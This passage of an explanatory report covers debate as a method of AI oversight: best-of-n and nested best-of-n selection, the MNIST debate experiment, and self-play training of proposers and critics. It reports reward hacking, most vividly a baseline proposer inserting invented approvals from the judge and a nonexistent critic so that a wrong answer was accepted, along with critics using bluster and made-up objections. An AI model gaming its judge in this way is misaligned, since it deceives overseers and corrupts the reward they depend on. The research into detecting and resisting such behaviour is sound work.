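The problem is more serious for a proposer that chooses its own answer. If the developer selects the proposal before the critic replies, the critic cannot influence the choice of answer. The proposer is then exactly as accurate as it would be without a critic, however good the later debate is. Greedy selection therefore can't reproduce the main benefit developers hope for from training with a critic.

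Greedy selection is safe when no reply will follow. If a critic has the last word and the proposal is already fixed, the judge's score for each critique is the final result, so the critic does best by choosing the sample with the lowest score. For earlier speeches, nested best-of-n instead scores each draft by the result after the replies.

Greedy selection is appealing because it takes much less computation than an exhaustive search. With three rounds, two debaters and 16 drafts per speech, it requires 96 usable drafts. Exploring every combination, with 16 options for each of the six speeches in turn, would require 16^6, or about 16.8 million, complete debates.

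### Whether selection resembles moderate training

After Khan and colleagues published their results, a reader objected in an online discussion that the debaters had never been trained to persuade the judge. The reader had expected weight updates and thought that relying on selection made the findings much less general. Another participant replied that best-of-n is a very good approximation of reinforcement learning.

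Dan Valentine, one of the paper's authors, thought best-of-n with the judge's own preferences was a reasonable approximation of "moderate amounts of RL training". But he agreed that the difference between the two mattered, because real training could apply much more optimization pressure and produce debaters with a wider range of ratings.

The evidence from single models mostly supports Valentine's version. Gao and colleagues found a similar relationship between the proxy score and true quality under best-of-n and training, so a decline in true quality under best-of-n is a good reason to expect one in training. Seeing no decline under best-of-n is much weaker evidence that training won't cause one, because training can reinforce a rare trick repeatedly. A trick that appears in one of every 100,000 answers would appear in all of them after only five tenfold increases.

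Best-of-n and training also overlap. A developer can fine-tune a model on its own best-of-n outputs, as Meta did with Llama 2, so that the model learns to produce similar outputs without selection. Repeating the process would let the changes accumulate in the weights. It is still unclear whether best-of-n approximates training for debate, because the results on over-optimisation come from one model optimised against a fixed reward, while in self-play training the opponent changes too.

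## Searching the whole debate tree with nested best-of-n

For a critic to affect which answer the proposer gives, the developer has to sample possible replies to every candidate answer and have the judge score the finished debates before choosing an answer. These possible debates form a tree in which each answer branches into several critiques, and each critique can branch into several rebuttals. Every path from the question to a final speech is one complete debate.

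### Handwritten digits and a search program

The first machine experiment on debate already used this kind of lookahead. In 2018, language models could not yet argue well enough to test debate, so Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Both debaters see an image that is hidden from the judge. One debater names the true digit and the other names a false one. They take turns revealing one non-black pixel to the judge, who decides which of the two digits is more likely after seeing four or six pixels.

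The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% from four.

A program chose the debaters' moves by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Go programs also use. Before each move, it simulated 10,000 continuations of the game and got the judge's verdict at the end of each. It tried moves with better results more often, but still tried moves it had rarely explored. It then revealed the pixel it had tried most often.

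| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player's win rate, lie fixed in advance | Honest player's win rate, lie can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

When the lie was fixed in advance, the program played a separate game for each of the nine false digits, and the honest player had to win all nine. In the other version, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, so it could switch digits during the game. Much of the honest player's advantage depended on holding the liar to one claim. A liar committed to an 8 has to keep finding pixels that suit an 8, whatever the honest player reveals.

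Committing to a claim also reduced the advantage of moving last. With six pixels and a committed claim, the honest player won 87.4% of games when it moved first and 90.4% when it moved second. When the lie could change, the honest player won 67.4% moving first and 81.5% moving second.

In most of the lies that still succeeded, the liar claimed that another digit was an 8 or a 9, for example that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. The honest player could have disproved a false 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rule didn't allow it. Restricting evidence can therefore make particular lies easier to defend.

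In this game, near-optimal play usually favoured the truth. On the images where the honest player beat every lie, a debater free to choose its digit would have done best by naming the true one. But the debaters could not lie about a pixel, whereas a debater using language can misrepresent its evidence as well as its conclusion.

More recent programs have searched over arguments in ordinary language. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) describes a system that prepares for competitive debates by drafting several main claims, then possible attacks on each claim, then defences against those attacks, and so on. It rates each claim with a recursive formula similar to minimax. The ratings come from two models that estimate how strongly one argument attacks or supports another, not from a judge's verdict on a whole debate. They are useful for preparing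 a speech, but a developer can't use them to determine what reward a judge would give.

### Best responses when nobody can list the moves

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a program can try every move many times, but a 100-word speech using a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^400 possible versions, most of them gibberish. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied how players could learn to play well in a game with this many possible moves. They assumed that each player has a best-response oracle, a procedure that returns the best move against everything the opponent has done so far.

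They measured learning by regret, which is how much more a player would have won over T games by playing the single best move every time. If both players in a zero-sum game keep their average regret low, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

An exact oracle is not enough for this. Earlier research had shown that an efficient algorithm using one can still have regret that grows with √N, where N is the number of possible moves. The problem is that a player who always gives the exact best reply to past play is predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent could work out that reply and beat it every time. If the oracle adds random noise to the payoffs before choosing, regret grows only as

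√(T × ln N)

For N = 10^400 speeches, √N is 10^200, but ln N is about 921. Ignoring constant factors, average regret would fall to 0.1 after about 92,000 debates. Chen and colleagues also proved a similar bound for a stricter kind of regret. That result matters for games that aren't zero-sum, such as a debate in which the critic may agree with the proposer.

The researchers then tested whether noise helped in actual debates. Two copies of GPT-3.5 defended assigned answers to 100 reading questions for up to five rounds, and a third copy judged without seeing the text. After each round, the judge gave the debaters its probability for each answer. In one version, the researchers added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the probabilities each debater saw. In another, they made the debaters' wording more random. Both changes increased the share of correct verdicts, and combining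 them increased it most (p = 0.045 on a one-tailed test).

This is weak evidence. With three versions compared against the control, there is about a 13% chance that at least one would reach that level by luck, if the comparisons are independent. The debaters also weren't giving best responses in the theory's sense. GPT-3.5 saw the judge's feedback and wrote another speech, without comparing it with alternatives. Best-of-n is closer to a best-response oracle because it uses the judge's scores to choose among several speeches.

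### Working back from the final speech

Arcadia Alignment combined best-of-n with looking ahead in a procedure called nested best-of-n. For each question, it works as follows.

1. The proposer writes N solutions.
2. The critic writes M critiques of each solution.
3. If the protocol includes a rebuttal, the proposer writes R rebuttals to each critique.
4. The judge scores every complete debate from 0 to 1.
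5. The value of each critique is the average score of its rebuttals, with extra weight on high scores because the proposer chooses the rebuttal. Without rebuttals, it is simply the judge's score.
6. The value of each solution is the average value of its critiques, with extra weight on low values because the critic chooses the critique.
7. The solutions are ranked by value, and the best-of-n formula gives the probability of selecting each one.
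8. Proposer accuracy is the total probability of selecting a correct solution.

Only the last step uses the answer key, so the earlier steps use no information about the truth beyond what the judge and debaters have.

The weights in step 6 come from the best-of-n formula with the ranking reversed, so a best-of-m critic gives the most weight to the critique that leaves the solution with its lowest score. When m is 1, all the weights are equal and the critic is not optimised. As m increases, the weight shifts towards the most damaging critique, and the solution's value approaches its lowest score.

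After building the tree, a developer can vary the optimisation of the proposer, the critic and the rebuttal separately without calling the models again. This is why Arcadia Alignment did not use Monte Carlo tree search, which would need fewer calls. That method explores different branches depending on how strongly each player optimises, so a developer can't use a tree built for one setting to find out what would happen in another.

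### Three solutions and nine critiques

Suppose the proposer has written three solutions, and the critic has written three critiques of each. The scores below are invented.

| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads only the solution | **0.90** | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Scores after each critique | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.15 | 0.5, 0.45, 0.4 |
| Average critique | 0.30 | **0.55** | 0.45 |
| Best-of-2 critic | 0.21 | 0.38 | **0.43** |
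| Worst critique | 0.10 | 0.15 | **0.40** |

Without critiques, the judge prefers S1, which does badly under any criticism. S2 scores highest when averaged over critiques, and S3 scores highest under the most damaging critique. A best-of-2 critic gives the most damaging critique a weight of 5/9, the next 3/9 and the mildest 1/9. The value of S2 is therefore 0.15 × 5/9 + 0.6 × 3/9 + 0.9 × 1/9, or about 0.38, which is low enough to put S3 ahead. Even slight optimisation of the critic can therefore change which answer wins.

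This change is not obviously an improvement. Suppose the proposer also uses best-of-2, so it selects the top-ranked solution 5/9 of the time, the next 3/9 and the last 1/9. The table shows its accuracy if only one of the solutions is correct.

| | No critic | Average critique | Best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only S2 is correct | 33% | 56% | 33% |
| Only S3 is correct | 11% | 33% | 56% |

Optimising the critic helps if the critique that cut S2's score to 0.15 describes a real error, and does harm if the critic made the error up. The developer can't tell from the scores which of these happened.

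Rebuttals can help distinguish a made-up critique from a correct one. Suppose the damaging critique of S2 was made up, and three sampled rebuttals bring the score back to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. With best-of-2 for the rebuttal, the critique is worth 0.59. If the other scores stay the same, S2's value against a best-of-2 critic rises from 0.38 to 0.63, which puts it ahead of S3. If the critique was correct, the rebuttals might score only 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. S2's value would then be 0.40, and S3 would stay ahead. This works only if the judge finds true rebuttals more convincing than false ones.

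The critic can influence the proposer's answer only by changing how the solutions rank by value. If a harsher critic lowered every solution's value by 0.2, the proposer's win rate would fall but its accuracy would not change.

### A tree of 52,500 speeches

Arcadia Alignment tested the procedure on 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles with coloured grids) and miniF2F (mathematical theorems to prove in Lean). All three have reliable answer checkers. The researchers started with these tasks because they thought that if debate did not improve answers on them, it almost certainly would not on tasks without clear answers.

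The main debater was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers chose questions that it answered correctly in one to four of eight attempts, because selection can't improve accuracy on a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model, and the researchers repeated the tests with two other debaters and two other judges.

The full tree for each question had 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Sampling it took about 52,500 calls to the debater and cost about $500. Judging it cost only about $3 because the judge answered with a single word. At these prices, full trees for all 28 questions would cost about $14,000 for one debater model.

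Almost all of this cost comes from the rebuttals. A tree with only solutions and critiques needs 2,550 calls, or about $25 per question at the same average price. Adding 20 critic replies to every rebuttal would take a million more calls and cost about $10,000 more. Nested best-of-n is therefore practical only for very short debates.

### What a critique and a rebuttal added

The first test used no critic and chose solutions by the judge's score alone. On the grid puzzles, this raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, heavier selection increased the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, which is the usual sign of judge exploitation.

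Adding a critic mostly corrected this. The win rate fell and accuracy rose on the programming problems and Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles, but lowered it on the Lean proofs.

| Task | Selection by the judge alone | With a critic added | With a rebuttal added | Compared with more thinking by the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Judge exploitation | More accurate | More accurate still | Debate did better |
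| Grid puzzles | Accuracy rose about 20 points | More accurate | More accurate still | Debate did better |
| Lean proofs | Judge exploitation | More accurate | Less accurate | More thinking did better |

The last column comes from a control for the amount of text. A debate with a critique and rebuttal uses far more computation than a solution alone, so the gains might have come from the extra computation rather than the argument. To test this, Arcadia Alignment had the proposer write new solutions with a thinking budget as long as the longest debate. This improved the solutions in all three domains, but debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles. In two of the three domains, selecting more heavily among the new solutions still led to judge exploitation, because longer thinking improves the solutions but doesn't make the judge harder to fool.

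The control gives one debate and one solution the same length, but it does not equalise the cost of the whole procedure, because the full tree has 1,000 rebuttals for every solution. A developer with $500 to spend on a question could instead sample thousands of carefully reasoned solutions, though the judge would still have to choose among them.

The results on Lean proofs may come from the kind of claim the judge has to check. In a programming debate, the proposer can trace its code on the critic's input, and the judge can follow the steps. In a Lean debate, the critic might say that a theorem the proof relies on doesn't exist in Lean's library, and the proposer might reply that it does, but the judge can't look it up. Since the proposer could not concede, it defended wrong proofs as confidently as right ones. The proposer's win rate rose more on Lean than in the other domains when it could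 reply, as this explanation would predict, but Arcadia Alignment did not test the explanation.

Other experiments also produced conflicting results on rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no measurable difference, while Kenton and colleagues found that, in training, a rebuttal helped a weakened judge but not their standard one. The Arcadia Alignment judges were probably at a particular disadvantage because they had to answer without working through the problem first.

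To test this, the researchers let the Qwen judge reason before answering on the programming problems, and sampled its verdict eight times for each debate. Accuracy rose clearly when there was no critic, but hardly changed when there was one. Some of the critic's benefit in the main experiment therefore came from reasoning the judge could have done itself. The larger part came from the stronger debater, whose speeches helped more than extra reasoning by the judge.

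The broad pattern also held for a random sample of 30 questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in some, but not all, of 50 attempts. Rebuttals helped more on the puzzles in this sample. The results still cover only a few dozen questions and one set of instructions for each role, and Arcadia Alignment warns against drawing broad conclusions.

### Why a harsher critic made so little difference

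Optimising either the critic or the rebuttal had almost no effect on proposer accuracy in any of the three domains. A critic that simply followed its instructions did about as well as one whose most damaging critiques received most of the weight.

The strongest evidence for optimising the critic came from programming debates with rebuttals, where a stronger critic seemed to help once the proposer was also under heavy selection. Without rebuttals, a stronger critic had an erratic or negative effect. This fits the worked example, in which a rebuttal restores the score of a solution that the critic has attacked unfairly. But when Arcadia Alignment estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the questions, solutions and critiques, it could not tell whether the benefit was real.

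The experiment would probably have missed a small benefit. Optimising the critic puts most of the weight on a few critiques, so the estimate becomes noisier as the effect should be getting larger. With 50 critiques and no optimisation, each solution's value is an average of 50 scores. With a best-of-10 critic, the weighted average is only about as reliable as an average of 10 scores, and with best-of-20, about 5.

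There was also little room for improvement on the programming problems and puzzles, because selecting solutions with an ordinary critic had already brought accuracy close to its ceiling. Arcadia Alignment suggests that an optimised critic might matter only on harder questions, or once the proposer has learned to exploit the ordinary one. In some of the tests with a critic, accuracy began to level off or fall at the highest levels of selection, which could be the beginning of such exploitation.

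However, best-of-n changed the proposer's win rate by more than 20 points and was strong enough to cause judge exploitation without a critic. The null result therefore does show that an ordinary critic can withstand an amount of selection that a judge alone cannot.

Another possible reason is that an optimised critic penalises solutions whose scores vary a lot, whether or not the solutions are wrong. Suppose one solution's scores average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and another's average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of ten scores will average about 0.29 for the first solution and 0.42 for the second, so the optimised critic will tend to reverse their ranking. This is useful if the low scores come from critiques that found a real error, but harmful if they come from the judge's inconsistency or a critic's confident tone.

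### Two wrong programs

Optimising the critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, where the optimised critic was better at finding a specific input that made the program fail. Such an input is the most convincing evidence a critic can offer, but finding one was close to the limit of what Sonnet 4.6 could do without private reasoning.

One of these problems concerns a random walk on a tree with N arms, each M steps long. The walk starts at the centre, and the program has to calculate the average number of steps until it has visited every point. The proposer had guessed the formula

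N × M × (N × M + N − 1)

because it gave the right answer, 20, for the example in the problem, where N and M are both 2.

A weak critique tested several small cases. For two arms of length one, it calculated an average of 6 steps, which matched the formula, and described the formula as "accidentally" right again. It still claimed that the formula must fail somewhere. The judge gave the program a score of 0.59.

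In a stronger critique, the critic tried the same case and calculated an average of 4 steps. Since the formula gives 6, the critic declared it wrong, and the program's score fell to 0.0. Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful counterexample, and the formula does fail on this input. But the true average is 5, so both critics made arithmetic mistakes, and only this one exposed the error in the program. The walk takes one step to reach the end of an arm, one to return, and an average of three more to reach the other end.

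The critique improved the reward because the judge reached the right verdict. But the judge did not check the critic's calculation, or it would have found the mistake. A critic that made a similar mistake about a correct program might have been just as persuasive.

On another problem, optimising the critic made the proposer less accurate. The task was to buy two types of machine to reach a production target at the lowest cost. The proposer's program searched for the best number of the second type by repeatedly comparing the costs of two candidate numbers and discarding part of the range. This method is reliable only if the cost falls to a single lowest point and then rises.

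The critic's strongest critique was correct that the cost might not behave like this, but the critic could not find an input that proved it. In one attempt, the first type of machine makes 2 items and costs 3, the second makes 3 items and costs 4, and the target is 6 items. The critic calculated the costs as 9, 7 and 8 for zero, one and two machines of the second type. The correct costs are 9, 10 and 8, which rise and then fall, as the critic suspected. The program still gets this case right because it checks all three options.

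Raising the target to 9 items would have given the critic a counterexample. The program compares buying one machine of the second type, for a total cost of 13, with buying two, for a total of 14, and discards buying three. It then reports a minimum cost of 13, although buying three would cost only 12.

The critic's suspicion was therefore right, and a working example was close to one it had already tried. Sampling more critiques didn't help because none of them contained that example. When no critique has good evidence, selection can only favour the one that sounds most damaging, and a critic can write such a critique of a correct program too. Private reasoning or a tool for running code might help more than extra samples on problems like this.

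### Averaging critiques or choosing the harshest

A comment under Arcadia Alignment's post reports a follow-up analysis that helps explain the null result. Sampling more critiques can improve the choice of solution in two ways. The developer can average their scores to estimate more reliably how well a solution stands up to ordinary criticism, or use the extra samples to find the most damaging critique. The follow-up compared the two methods using the same number of samples. Averaging had a large effect, while choosing the harshest critique had very little, except in the programming debates with rebuttals.

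The original comparison hid this difference. In Arcadia Alignment's results for a critic without optimisation, each solution's value was already an average over 50 critiques, which is a much stronger baseline than a single critique from the same critic.

Averaging helps because a single score depends heavily on which critique the critic happens to write. Suppose the scores of a correct solution average 0.55 and those of a wrong one average 0.45, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the correct solution scores higher 59% of the time with one critique of each, 77% with the average of 10, and 95% with the average of 50.

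In the worked example, ranking the solutions by one random critique of each puts S2 first two thirds of the time. Ranking them by the average of all three critiques always puts it first. This is an improvement only if S2 is correct, because averaging does not remove errors the critiques share.

The comment also compares these results with majority voting, which recent research had found to work as well as more elaborate ways of combining answers. Given that research, the debate-like method's lead of about 20 points was surprising. One possible reason is that the model usually got these questions wrong. Voting picks the answer the model gives most often, which on such questions may be a common mistake. Averaging critiques can pick a correct solution that appears only a few times among the 50, if it stands up to criticism better than the others.

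## How self-play training updates the debaters

Self-play training updates the debaters as it proceeds, so each new debate is between slightly different models, whereas nested best-of-n leaves the model unchanged. Early experiments assigned the debaters right or wrong answers to defend, so the experiments could only measure whether training made debates more useful to a judge. In 2026, researchers trained a proposer to write its own answers and measured whether those answers improved.

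### Early training on assigned answers

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 2 to argue about stories that the judge could not read. Earlier attempts at the company had struggled because the models failed to engage with their opponents. In the new version, the model wrote one argument for each of two possible answers without seeing the opposing argument, and a judge model read both arguments.

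The debater's reward came from the judge's logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities, and did not depend on the answer key. The argument for answer A received A's logit minus B's, and the argument for B received the reverse. If the judge gave A a 73% chance and B a 27% chance, the rewards were about +1 and −1. One model wrote both arguments, so it learned from both the winning and the losing argument in each debate.

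Later versions of the debater beat earlier ones, and best-of-n made trained debaters even more persuasive. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps because Anthropic was also training the judge, using the correct answers. Stronger debaters don't explain the rise, since these figures average over the same set of debaters at every step. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. More persuasive debaters had no clear effect on accuracy.

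In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the judge first, then kept it fixed while the debaters trained. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier experiments. Without fine-tuning, it was overconfident and agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. A judge that agreed so often would have made consultancy an easy baseline for debate to beat.

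The debaters were copies of Llama3-8B, a small open model. They first learned to imitate speeches by people and by GPT-4-Turbo, then trained on debates against themselves. Each debater gave two speeches and could read its opponent's first speech before writing its second.

### Turning one debate into three comparisons

Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO takes pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled, and trains the model to make the better response more likely relative to the worse. It is easier to set up than most reinforcement learning, but it needs labels, and an opening speech is hard to label because its value depends on the rest of the debate. The researchers obtained their labels by splitting each debate into branches.

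1. One debater, picked at random, writes two versions of its opening speech. Its opponent writes one.
2. In each of the two resulting debates, the chosen debater writes two versions of its closing speech, and the opponent again writes one.
3. The judge reads all four finished debates and gives the probability that the chosen debater's answer is correct.
4. A closing speech's score is the judge's probability for its debate. An opening speech's score is the average for the two debates that contain it.

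Suppose the first opening leads to debates that score 0.8 and 0.6, and the second to debates that score 0.5 and 0.3. The openings then score 0.7 and 0.4. This gives three training pairs: the two openings, the two closings that follow the first opening, and the two that follow the second. Doing this for both sides of 1,252 questions produced 7,512 pairs.

In self-play training, an opening speech's score reflects how the opponent answers it. Khan and colleagues' best-of-n selection could not measure this because it compared each draft with a placeholder.

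Ordinary DPO records only which speech did better, so it treats a narrow win and a crushing one alike. Arnesen and colleagues kept the margin. If the judge's probabilities for two speeches are c₁ and c₂, the model trains towards this preference for the first:

1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (c₁ − c₂)))

The target is 89% for the two openings in the example and 80% for each pair of closings. Ordinary DPO would push towards 100% in all three cases.

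The targets also determine how far the model should move. The penalty for departing from the original model was 0.5, so the judge's lead is multiplied by 7/0.5 = 14 in the exponent. A lead of 0.1 in the judge's probability should therefore multiply the odds of the leading speech relative to the other by e^1.4, or about 4, and a lead of 0.3 by about 67. Apart from a small extra term in the training objective, this exponential reweighting is the target of KL-regularised reinforcement learning with β equal to 1/14.

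Keeping the margin produced better debaters. Debaters trained with the logarithm or the log-odds of the judge's probability beat one trained by ordinary DPO in 67% and 71% of debates, respectively. Both lost narrowly to the debater trained with the probability itself, which is the version the researchers adopted. They ran the whole procedure twice. The second time, they added debates by the improved model and retrained from the original starting point on all the pairs.

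### What the trained debaters did for the judge

Training raised the debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. On 433 new questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with those that had only imitated earlier speeches. Arnesen and colleagues had not rewarded accuracy, and half the speeches still defended wrong answers. Training also made consultants more persuasive. They convinced the judge about half the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

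The researchers added two stronger baselines to find out which part of a debate helps. Both used the trained consultants, one for each answer. In ensembled consultancy, the judge rates the two consultants separately and the researchers average the ratings. In double consultancy, the judge reads both together, although neither consultant has seen the other's speeches. The table shows accuracy averaged over all stages of training.

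| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, rated separately | 72% |
| Two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| Two debaters | 77% |

Debate had a 9-point advantage over a single consultant. Hearing both sides accounted for 4 of those points, and comparing them directly accounted for 3 more. The other 2 points came from the remaining differences, including the chance to refute the opponent. Refutation may not have contributed at all, because debates with only one speech per side, where nobody can reply, were just as accurate. Another difference is that the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had not, which changed how they argued.

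Debaters almost doubled the amount of the story they quoted over training. Consultants quoted about 70% less, though this result was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated quotes from their first. When the researchers replaced the judge with an unmodified GPT-4o, the debaters' ranking hardly changed, and their win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was only 0.51 for consultants, so much of what they had learned worked mainly on the judge they had trained against.

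The judge could also be right on questions that the debaters' own model got wrong. Before self-play, when the debater could choose which answer to defend, it picked the wrong one on about a third of the questions. On those questions, the judge was right 65.7% of the time after a debate and 56.7% after a single consultancy.

Julian Michael, one of the three researchers, said in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that debate had made supervisors more accurate, but the goal was to train models to be more accurate themselves. Michael expected this to need far more human feedback and computing power. Michael also raised an awkward case that two-option questions leave out, in which both debaters give wrong answers and the judge must choose between them in a way that still pushes the model in the right direction.

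### One model in both roles

Training with a proposer and a critic avoids that choice because there is only one answer to assess. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model this way in 2026 on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school pupils. Carro and colleagues say the experiment provided the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking.

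The debater model was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that could still improve on these problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems, which the researchers kept out of training. The debater model started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it. The researchers used the answer key to measure accuracy but not to train the debaters.

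The proposer and critic share one set of weights but get different instructions. Every training batch contains debates in which the model learns as the proposer and others in which it learns as the critic. Sharing weights halves the memory needed, and learning to find errors might also help the model avoid them. But the two roles could interfere with each other, and Kenton and colleagues did not test separate weights.

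A debate has several turns but ends in a single verdict, so training requires a way to measure how each turn affected that verdict. The training algorithm does this by varying one turn at a time.

1. The procedure picks a turn at random. With a proposal and a critique, each has an even chance.
2. The model writes any earlier turns once, and these stay fixed.
3. At the chosen turn, the model writes several alternative speeches.
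4. The model finishes each of these debates by writing every later turn once. The judge votes eight times on each debate, and the share of votes becomes the reward.
5. The algorithm updates the weights using only the alternatives at the chosen turn.

Suppose the procedure picks the critique, and the model writes four critiques of the same solution. They win 1, 2, 4 and 5 of their eight votes each, giving rewards of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.625. Because the solution is the same, any difference in reward comes from the critique or from noise in the votes. Google's training algorithm is proprietary, but algorithms of this kind commonly compare each reward with the group's average, here 0.375. Training would then make the last two critiques more likely and the first two less likely.

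When the procedure picks the proposal, it scores each alternative solution against only one critique, so a good solution can score badly because the critic happened to write a damaging reply. Arcadia Alignment reduced this noise by averaging scores over 50 critiques of every solution. In training, the noise has to average out over many problems and updates instead.

Varying one turn also takes much less compute than branching at every turn. With eight alternatives per turn, a debate with a proposal, critique and rebuttal would have 512 endings if it branched every time, compared with eight if it branched once. However, each problem in a batch then trains only one turn, so about half of the batch improves the solutions in a two-turn debate, and only about a third does in a three-turn debate.

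### Closing 45% of the gap

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two ways of training a proposer alone. In the RLAIF baseline, the judge read the solution without a critique. In the RLVR run, an answer checker replaced the judge, so this run shows roughly what the model could learn from a perfect reward. The table gives the highest accuracy each method reached on the validation problems.

| Training method | Training runs | Peak proposer accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
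|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 3 | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Proposal and critique | 4 | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| Answer checker (RLVR) | 1 | 77.30% | 75.85% |

The headline result is that debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer checker:

- gain from debate: 74.74 − 72.63 = 2.11 points
- gain from the answer checker: 77.30 − 72.63 = 4.67 points
- share recovered: 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

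The model got about two more problems right in every hundred. The percentage sounds larger because it is a share of a small gap, which also makes it sensitive to small errors. The share would have been 57% if the single RLVR run had peaked one point lower and 37% if it had peaked one point higher.

Training with the judge alone still produced a model that outperformed the judge by about 6 points at its peak. A weak judge can therefore improve a stronger model without a critic, as long as training stops before performance declines.

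Knowing when to stop training is the harder problem. In the baseline, which used the judge alone, accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while accuracy with debate levelled off near its peak. Kenton and colleagues found the peaks using the answer key, which developers would not have on the tasks that debate is meant for. They would see only the reward, which kept rising in the baseline after accuracy had started to fall. Comparing peaks therefore makes the baseline look better than it would be in practice, and the researchers consider debate's stability more important than its two extra points of accuracy.

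The researchers don't know why debate reached a higher peak, but they suspect that a reliable judge let the model keep learning mathematics for longer before persuasion became the easier way to raise the reward.

Under RLVR, where an answer checker supplies the rewards, the model earned much more on the training problems than on new ones. The gap was much smaller under both methods that used the judge. A smaller gap is not necessarily better, because a trick that fools the judge on one problem tends to work on others. Runs with less training data also suggested that such tricks carry over.

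### How the baseline lost its judge

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking in these experiments as a fall in the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. This correlation declined steadily with the judge alone but stayed stable for much longer with debate, so correct solutions continued to receive more reward than wrong ones.

As the correlation fell, the baseline proposer added fake comments from the judge and from an imaginary critic to more of its solutions. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and sometimes said that the problem was flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

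In one problem from late in a baseline run, a boss leaves nine letters on a pile, in order, during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch the secretary has typed the eighth letter. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the remaining letters.

The proposer counted the combinations of the first seven letters that might still be in the pile, assumed that the ninth would come next, and answered 2^7, or 128. But the secretary may have typed the ninth letter before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for the ninth, and the correct total is 704.

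After reaching 128, the proposer filled the rest of its solution with invented reviews. In one, it claimed that "Bob can't find flaws", using the experiment's name for the critic, although no critic took part. In another, it had the judge approve the count of seven independent choices. The real judge then repeated the same argument and ruled the answer correct.

A debate from a similar stage of training shows how a critic can expose an error in a nearly correct answer. The task was to find the smallest possible value of a product. The proposer answered about 15.86, while the true minimum is about 15.97. The proposer had found a lower limit of about 3.62 for one quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. In fewer than 100 words, the critic pointed out that an equation that needed three real solutions would have only one at that value. The judge checked this, agreed, and ruled against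 the proposer.

These two examples don't show how often critiques of this quality occurred. Trained critics also used bluster and made-up objections, and the stable results depended on limiting the length of their critiques.

The researchers also tried two ways of making the judge's task easier without a critic, but neither helped. In the first, the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the one it judged better. They hoped a correct solution would expose a wrong one, but the model learned to exploit the judge faster than in a matched baseline. In the second, the proposer had to write short numbered steps that the judge could check one by one. Accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell faster, perhaps because the format interfered with the mathematics.

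### Whether the two players kept learning

The win rate in self-play is a poor guide to progress because both players change together. If the proposer and the critic improve equally, the proposer may win 55% of debates at both the start and end of training, just as it might if neither had learned anything.

Kenton and colleagues used cross-play, in which proposers debate critics from 5% of the training run earlier or later. If a later proposer does better than an earlier one against the same critic, the proposer has improved. If a later critic lowers the same proposer's win rate, the critic has improved.

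The critic improved consistently for about the first 25% of training and the proposer for about the first 40%. After that, neither showed a consistent trend. Accuracy on the validation problems levelled off at about the same time as the proposer did.

This test also bears on whether self-play might cycle between honesty and lying, as Irving and colleagues worried. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear sign of cycles, but a comparison between neighbouring versions would easily miss a slow one. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who switches from rock to paper to scissors beats the previous version each time and so appears to keep improving. Only a match against the original version would show that scissors loses to rock. A stronger test would pit the final proposer against very early critics, or the final critic against very early proposers.

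To test whether the critic had stopped improving because it could no longer tell right solutions from wrong ones, the researchers ran a separate experiment in which they trained only the critic and based its reward on the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The model could therefore recognise errors better than it could convince this judge of them. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge rarely changed them.

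### Models with instructions to mislead

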